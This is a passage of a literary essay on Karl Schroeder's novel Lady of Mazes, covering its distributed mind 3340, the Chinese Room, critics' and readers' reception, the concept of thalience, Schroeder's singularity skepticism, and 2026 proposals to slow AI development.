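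If 3340 is as formidable as the plot requires, though, it must be drawing on its users' human abilities, such as judging a stranger's mood or passing convincingly for somebody's ancestor, and not merely using them as switches. A trillion people each taking one step a second would manage a trillion steps a second, far fewer than the processor in an ordinary phone, which has billions of transistors switching up to billions of times a second. This reliance on human abilities would explain why the Book uses social roles. It also makes the arrangement more disturbing, since it uses people's intelligence for ends they have not chosen.

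Grady, also on Goodreads, asks whether people who willingly do a job for an institution they don't understand have given up their independent worth. We don't usually think this of employees of large companies, though most of them are in roughly that position. But employees can find out who is in charge and what the company sells, while the Book's users don't know there is anything to find out.

### How to fight a Chinese Room

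Walton ends her list of questions about the novel by asking how you would fight back if a Chinese Room started to attack your home. The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, which the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) revisits. A man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room and follows an English rule book for handling Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program.

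A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole room, including the rule book, and that the man is only a part. The philosopher Ned Block had already imagined a case closer to the Good Book, in which the people of China, linked by radio, follow simple instructions and together run the program of a single mind. He doubted that such a nation would have experiences. Schroeder's 3340 may have none either, but Teven's defenders still have to deal with its actions.

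Walton offers no answer, and the usual methods of war do not help much. Capturing an enemy general is pointless if no general holds the plan. Persuading one invader to stop does little if the Book can assign the same role to somebody else. The invaders are not exactly guilty, either, since many may think they are helping. Elisabeth Carey, reviewing the novel for the fan association NESFA, enjoyed how hard it becomes to say who the villain is, or whether there is one.

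The one weakness of a room like this is that it needs people willing to follow the rules. An opponent could kill them in enormous numbers. Cutting their communications would be kinder, and the Archipelago's firebreaks might do that, but they evidently did not stop the Book from spreading. The opponent could also offer people something they would rather do. That is slow, and it has the same problem as refusing the telephone, because the first people to give up the Book lose everything it coordinates while their neighbours keep it. Prasad was amused that 3340 defeated the manifolds by working on their culture, while the anecliptics eventually resorted to brute force.

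### Livia's choice

Schroeder promises "three distinct visions of what the future of political institutions might look like" but doesn't say which three he means. The best fit is Bryan's list of the ways people in the novel avoid going mad when anyone can have any reality. Communities can separate into manifolds behind tech locks. They can all live in narratives, with votes and a Government to manage their common affairs and the anecliptics to keep the peace. Or they can hand their decisions to the rules of the Good Book.

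Livia has seen all three by the time she gets back to Teven. Schellenberg places the climax in Westerhaven, where Livia and a large cast have to make crucial choices about technology, but he doesn't give away the showdown. According to Publishers Weekly, Livia must choose among several models of a perfect society, and she finally sacrifices herself so that people can go on choosing, which prevents 3340 from completely subjugating humanity. Pflug and DD-B both confirm that Teven survives but is changed.

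A great many people die in the victory. Grady calls the end a bloodbath, finds the survivors oddly untroubled by it, and cannot see how the outcome was possible under the rules Schroeder had set up. Morgan McGuire, a Goodreads reviewer with expertise in many of the technologies involved, finds the rules consistent until the last chapters, which he thinks rely on a *deus ex machina*. These complaints are serious for a novel of ideas, because if Livia wins by a trick of the plot, the book tells us little about whether locks could hold off something like 3340.

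Her choice is easier to defend than the way she carries it out. Choosing her own vision, the first of the three, does keep other choices open, because a manifold could take up narratives inside its own borders while its neighbours declined them, whereas the Good Book, once it has become 3340, wants to remove every border. Bryan wonders whether the novel points to a fourth arrangement, which would keep the locks and the manifolds but remove the horizons that hide them from one another. The ending goes some way towards that, since Teven keeps its locks but its people lose their ignorance.

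A community free to choose anything could still choose the Good Book, and locks would help its neighbours only if they held. Livia does not seem to have permanently removed that danger. By the time of *Ventus*, 3340 has become known as a god, and people are still dealing with the consequences of its death.

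## Critics, readers and the debate about superintelligence

Most reviewers of *Lady of Mazes* in 2005 and 2006 admired it, and many also warned that it was hard. Russell Letson reviewed it for *Locus*, the trade magazine of science fiction, as early as March 2005, according to Author Wars' *Lady of Mazes* entry. Publishers Weekly called it challenging and expected many readers to go back for the nuances. Robert J. Wiersema praised it in *Quill and Quire*, a Canadian book-trade magazine, in November 2005, telling readers that the cracking sound they would hear about fifty pages in was their own brains splitting open.

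In *Review: Lady of Mazes*, John Joseph Adams (2005) rated science fiction on the scale of mineral hardness, placing Ben Bova's work at gypsum, Charles Stross's at diamond and Schroeder's novel at corundum, one step below diamond. Adams thought Tor and the Sci Fi Channel had made a mistake by choosing the book as a monthly pick in a joint promotion, because such a difficult novel would drive off more newcomers than it attracted. In September 2005, Russ Allbery called Schroeder one of the most overlooked writers of hard science fiction and declared the novel his Hugo nomination for the year. The only honour Author Wars lists for it is a nomination in the 2006 *Locus* readers' poll.

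### Where readers got lost

Schroeder explains very little in the first hundred pages. Arthur Bangs, who reviewed the book for SFFWorld in March 2006, defended this by arguing that the reader's confusion creates a bond with the heroes, who will soon be just as confused. The defence works for the Archipelago, but Livia knows her way around Westerhaven, so only the reader is lost in the opening chapters. Morgan McGuire, writing on Goodreads in 2018, nearly gave up on the book. He thought Schroeder gained nothing by holding back the basics for so long, and wrote out the explanation he wished he'd had.

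Readers disagree about which part of the book is weak. Christian Sauvé found the first third a slog and the rest hard to put down, apart from a rushed ending. Peter Tillman, in 2006 notes on Goodreads, lost patience with Teven and became more interested when the travellers reached the Archipelago. The FACT reading group, which discussed the novel in March 2007, preferred the opening on Teven, and one member said Schroeder seemed not to know what to do once his characters got to the Archipelago. Only four of the eight people there had finished the book, and one had not opened it, citing *Ventus*.

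The ending draws the most complaints. Tillman called it a bit incoherent, and the reviewer who compared narratives to personalized search thought the plot of the second half was murky and the parts that became clear were contrived. But Allbery was satisfied with the ending and found the book one of the leanest science-fiction novels he had read. Eilonwy, a Goodreads reader who reviewed the book in 2021, was delighted that the last chapters call back to the first.

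An argument in the FACT group shows why the book is hard to judge even for people who know physics. While travelling through space, the three companions set their house spinning to give themselves half of Earth's gravity, then look out through a telescope. A member of the group objected that they would see only a blur. If the house were ten metres across and spun on its own axis, it would have to turn about once every six seconds, which is slow enough for looking out of a window but too fast for using a telescope. Another member replied that inscape had edited the spin out of the picture. That may well be right, but the same reply would excuse almost any mistake in the novel. The blogger who reported the meeting thought that when characters can edit everything they see, their world may seem ordinary, or the author may seem ignorant of science.

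In Strange Horizons (March 2006), Ursula Pflug objected to Schroeder's treatment of nature. She had spent years on a remote farm, where a coyote once stopped to look at her and her infant son before ambling on. She was never sure whether the land was the animals' or hers, and she liked not knowing. In Raven, she wrote, the coyote would have wished her good morning in English. Pflug thought Schroeder had assumed, as enthusiasts for nanotechnology generally do, that an imitation of nature would satisfy people as well as the real thing, and she bet that the imitators would never get the smells right. Better engineering could fix the smells, but it could not so easily produce an animal with no interest in people, because somebody made Raven's animals for the people who live there.

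### Rave reviews and few buyers

Jo Walton read *Lady of Mazes* when it came out and expected everyone to be talking about it, but they weren't. In an August 2008 essay, written after a second reading, she called it one of the best pure science-fiction novels of recent years and said she was more impressed than before by how cleverly Schroeder had built it. She disagreed with those who found the characters thin, and praised the novel's description of chagrin as one of the best she had read. Walton later collected the essay in a book about rereading, and the Canadian site 49th Shelf reprinted it in 2014.

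In *Jo Walton on Lady of Mazes*, Schroeder replied that he wasn't surprised by the silence, only resigned to it. He wrote that the novel's reception summed up his career: "rave reviews, nobody buying." He gave no sales figures for it. Somebody had told him that the science fiction field can pay attention to only one thing at a time, and that its attention was then on Charles Stross. Meanwhile, thousands of people were discovering him through a free download of *Ventus*, which earned him nothing. He called *Lady of Mazes* in many ways his favourite of his books, and Livia the character closest to his heart.

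The book continues to find loyal readers, though few for a novel so well reviewed. Goodreads shows just under a thousand ratings, two-thirds of them four or five stars. One reader there, Peter, wrote in 2015 that he had read it several times and went back and forth each time over which side was right.

### Social media and inscape

By about 2012, readers had started to recognise parts of the online world in the novel. The reviewer who made the comparison with search engines had described Teven in 2005 as the future imagined as LiveJournal, an early blogging network. He now remarked that any social network would fit the description. Sauvé likened inscape to a kill file, a list used in early online discussion groups to hide posts from unwanted people. If conservatives and liberals could delete each other from view, he suggested, each side could have its utopia on the same streets.

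In 2018, McGuire thought that texting and social media had already replaced simple conversation with parallel façades, much as animas do in Westerhaven. He also thought a rudimentary inscape might be possible within ten years. In 2021, Eilonwy called the book "amazingly prescient".

These readers were recognising two different places, though. LiveJournal's users chose whose posts they read, as people on Teven choose their Societies. On a network where software ranks the posts, the company's system does most of the choosing, which is closer to the Archipelago. Nothing online in those years closely matched a manifold, whose members agree on what all of them will filter out. So the prediction these readers admired was mostly about filtering, and they paid much less attention to Schroeder's proposal for what to do about it.

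### Is there a following in AI safety?

There is very little evidence that *Lady of Mazes* is a cult favourite among readers who worry about superintelligence, although its story of a new kind of mind that conquers a civilization by recruiting its people ought to interest them. A handful of searches aimed at LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and readers in AI safety found no post that names Schroeder or the novel. Old comment threads are easy to miss, so somebody may well have recommended it there, but there is no sign of sustained discussion.

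People on these forums talk about the fiction that shaped them. In the comments on *Some longtermist fiction*, at the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader says they picked up Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* because someone else had credited it with starting them on such ideas long before they had heard of effective altruism. Someone started another thread, *recommendations for ea themed sci fi and fantasy*, to find enough suitable titles for a talk. A few similar remarks about *Lady of Mazes*, with dates, would be enough to show that the novel had mattered to somebody in the field.

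The closest thing to a connection between the novel and the debate about superintelligence is the praise on its back cover. Tor's page for the novel quotes Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the idea of the technological singularity famous. Vinge found in it glimpses of where communication and computing may be taking us. Stross called it the most thought-provoking hard science fiction he had read in the past year, although Schroeder uses Stross's *Singularity Sky* as an example of what is wrong with the genre. But publishers print such quotations to sell books, and both men were novelists praising a colleague. Their praise had made some members of the FACT group want to read the book. After it disappointed the group, some suspected that Vinge and Stross had overlooked the storytelling because they also put ideas first in their own writing.

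Some readers outside the field saw that the novel was about living with superhuman AI. In August 2013, a reviewer at the University of York wrote in *Books : reviews* that Schroeder asks how people can have any freedom or purpose among weakly godlike AIs. The reviewer thought he explored the question in depth and certainly didn't resolve it.

Schroeder's author biography on Goodreads claims that thalience, his concept from *Ventus*, has come into some use among people who work on AI and computer networks, but it gives no examples.

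### Thalience and the technological maximum

Thalience is Schroeder's word for an artificial mind whose identity is independent of its makers. A program that sorts the world into categories its programmers chose still reflects their opinions in a way, however clever it gets. A thalient mind would have worked out for itself what it is and what matters to it. Anyone who wants AI to stick to human purposes has reason to worry about that, and *Ventus* gives some support to the worry. The Winds, the AIs that run the planet, keep its people at a medieval level of technology, a limit those people never chose.

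In *Dragged into the AI hype cycle*, Schroeder explains why he thinks living minds differ from the usual picture of AI. He starts with a simple organism that, by swimming towards food, already divides the world into what matters to it and what doesn't. He thinks everything we call thinking grew out of this. He argues against seeing the organism as having a utility function, a fixed score that an agent tries to maximize. A living thing may have to change itself as well as its surroundings to survive, so there is no fixed agent for the score to belong to. He expects the reply that surviving by change is just the ultimate utility function, and says this misses the point of what is evolving.

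This is a reasonable account of what present machines may lack, but it is much less informative about what they can do. A system could have nothing at stake in its own existence and still outperform people at research or war. Schroeder wrote a novel about this possibility, in which 3340 conquers Teven whether or not it understands anything.

Schroeder seems to have become more skeptical of the singularity. In an earlier interview, *Singularity Weblog's Karl Schroeder the singularity is an old idea keep moving forward*, he thought it possible but not probable. In March 2025, introducing his newsletter essay *I Am the Very Model of a Singularitarian*, he called it "a ridiculous idea" and said we are getting a "Technological Maximum" instead. The name suggests that technology is approaching a ceiling, whereas believers in the singularity expect progress to keep accelerating. In spring 2026 he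 also recommended Stephen Jay Gould's *Full House* to his subscribers for its attack on the assumption that progress has a direction.

This position has become harder to defend over the past year. In May, Clark (2026) argued in *Import AI 458* that AI's growth rate is itself increasing. He wrote that some further progress is certain, because performance rises fairly predictably with the computing power and data used to build a system, and companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing centres. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells AI, and his argument extrapolates from a trend.

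None of this rules out a ceiling, since progress can speed up for years and then level off. But a ceiling is reassuring only if it is low, because one well above human ability would leave people with most of the problems that believers in the singularity worry about. "Ridiculous" was already a strong word in March 2025 and is harder to defend now.

Schroeder's political argument doesn't depend on his forecast, and he has lately emphasized the argument more. In *Alien Politics*, from about March 2026, he told subscribers not to worry about superintelligent AI and to design a political system that "gives standing to the incomprehensible". The votes in *Lady of Mazes* might be an early sketch of such a system. In the novel, however, the anecliptics have all the standing they could want, and the humans can't get a hearing. In *Where Do You Make the Cut?*, published that May, Schroeder (2026)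 asked his readers whether they are persons with agency or tools for something else to use, a question that users of the Good Book should have asked earlier. He thought the rapid rise of AI was about to make the question uncomfortable, though perhaps not because of the usual worry that people are handing their thinking to ChatGPT.

### Tech locks and the 2026 plans to slow AI

Proposals to slow the most advanced AI appeared in 2026, including the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July and a plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in November. There is no sign that the novel influenced either, but Schroeder describes a difficulty any such proposal faces. A laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, much as a person who refuses the telephone loses touch with the neighbours, so the decision has to be joint.

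The locks and the 2026 proposals differ in who has to obey them. Raven's people keep guns out of Raven but have no say over what Westerhaven builds. That works for guns that stop working at the border, but it would be little use against an AI whose mistakes could reach everyone, including people who wanted nothing to do with it. The proposals therefore bind the developers, whatever their own communities would prefer. The proposals' aim of slowing a technology down is also more modest than that of Raven's people, who meant to do without guns for good.
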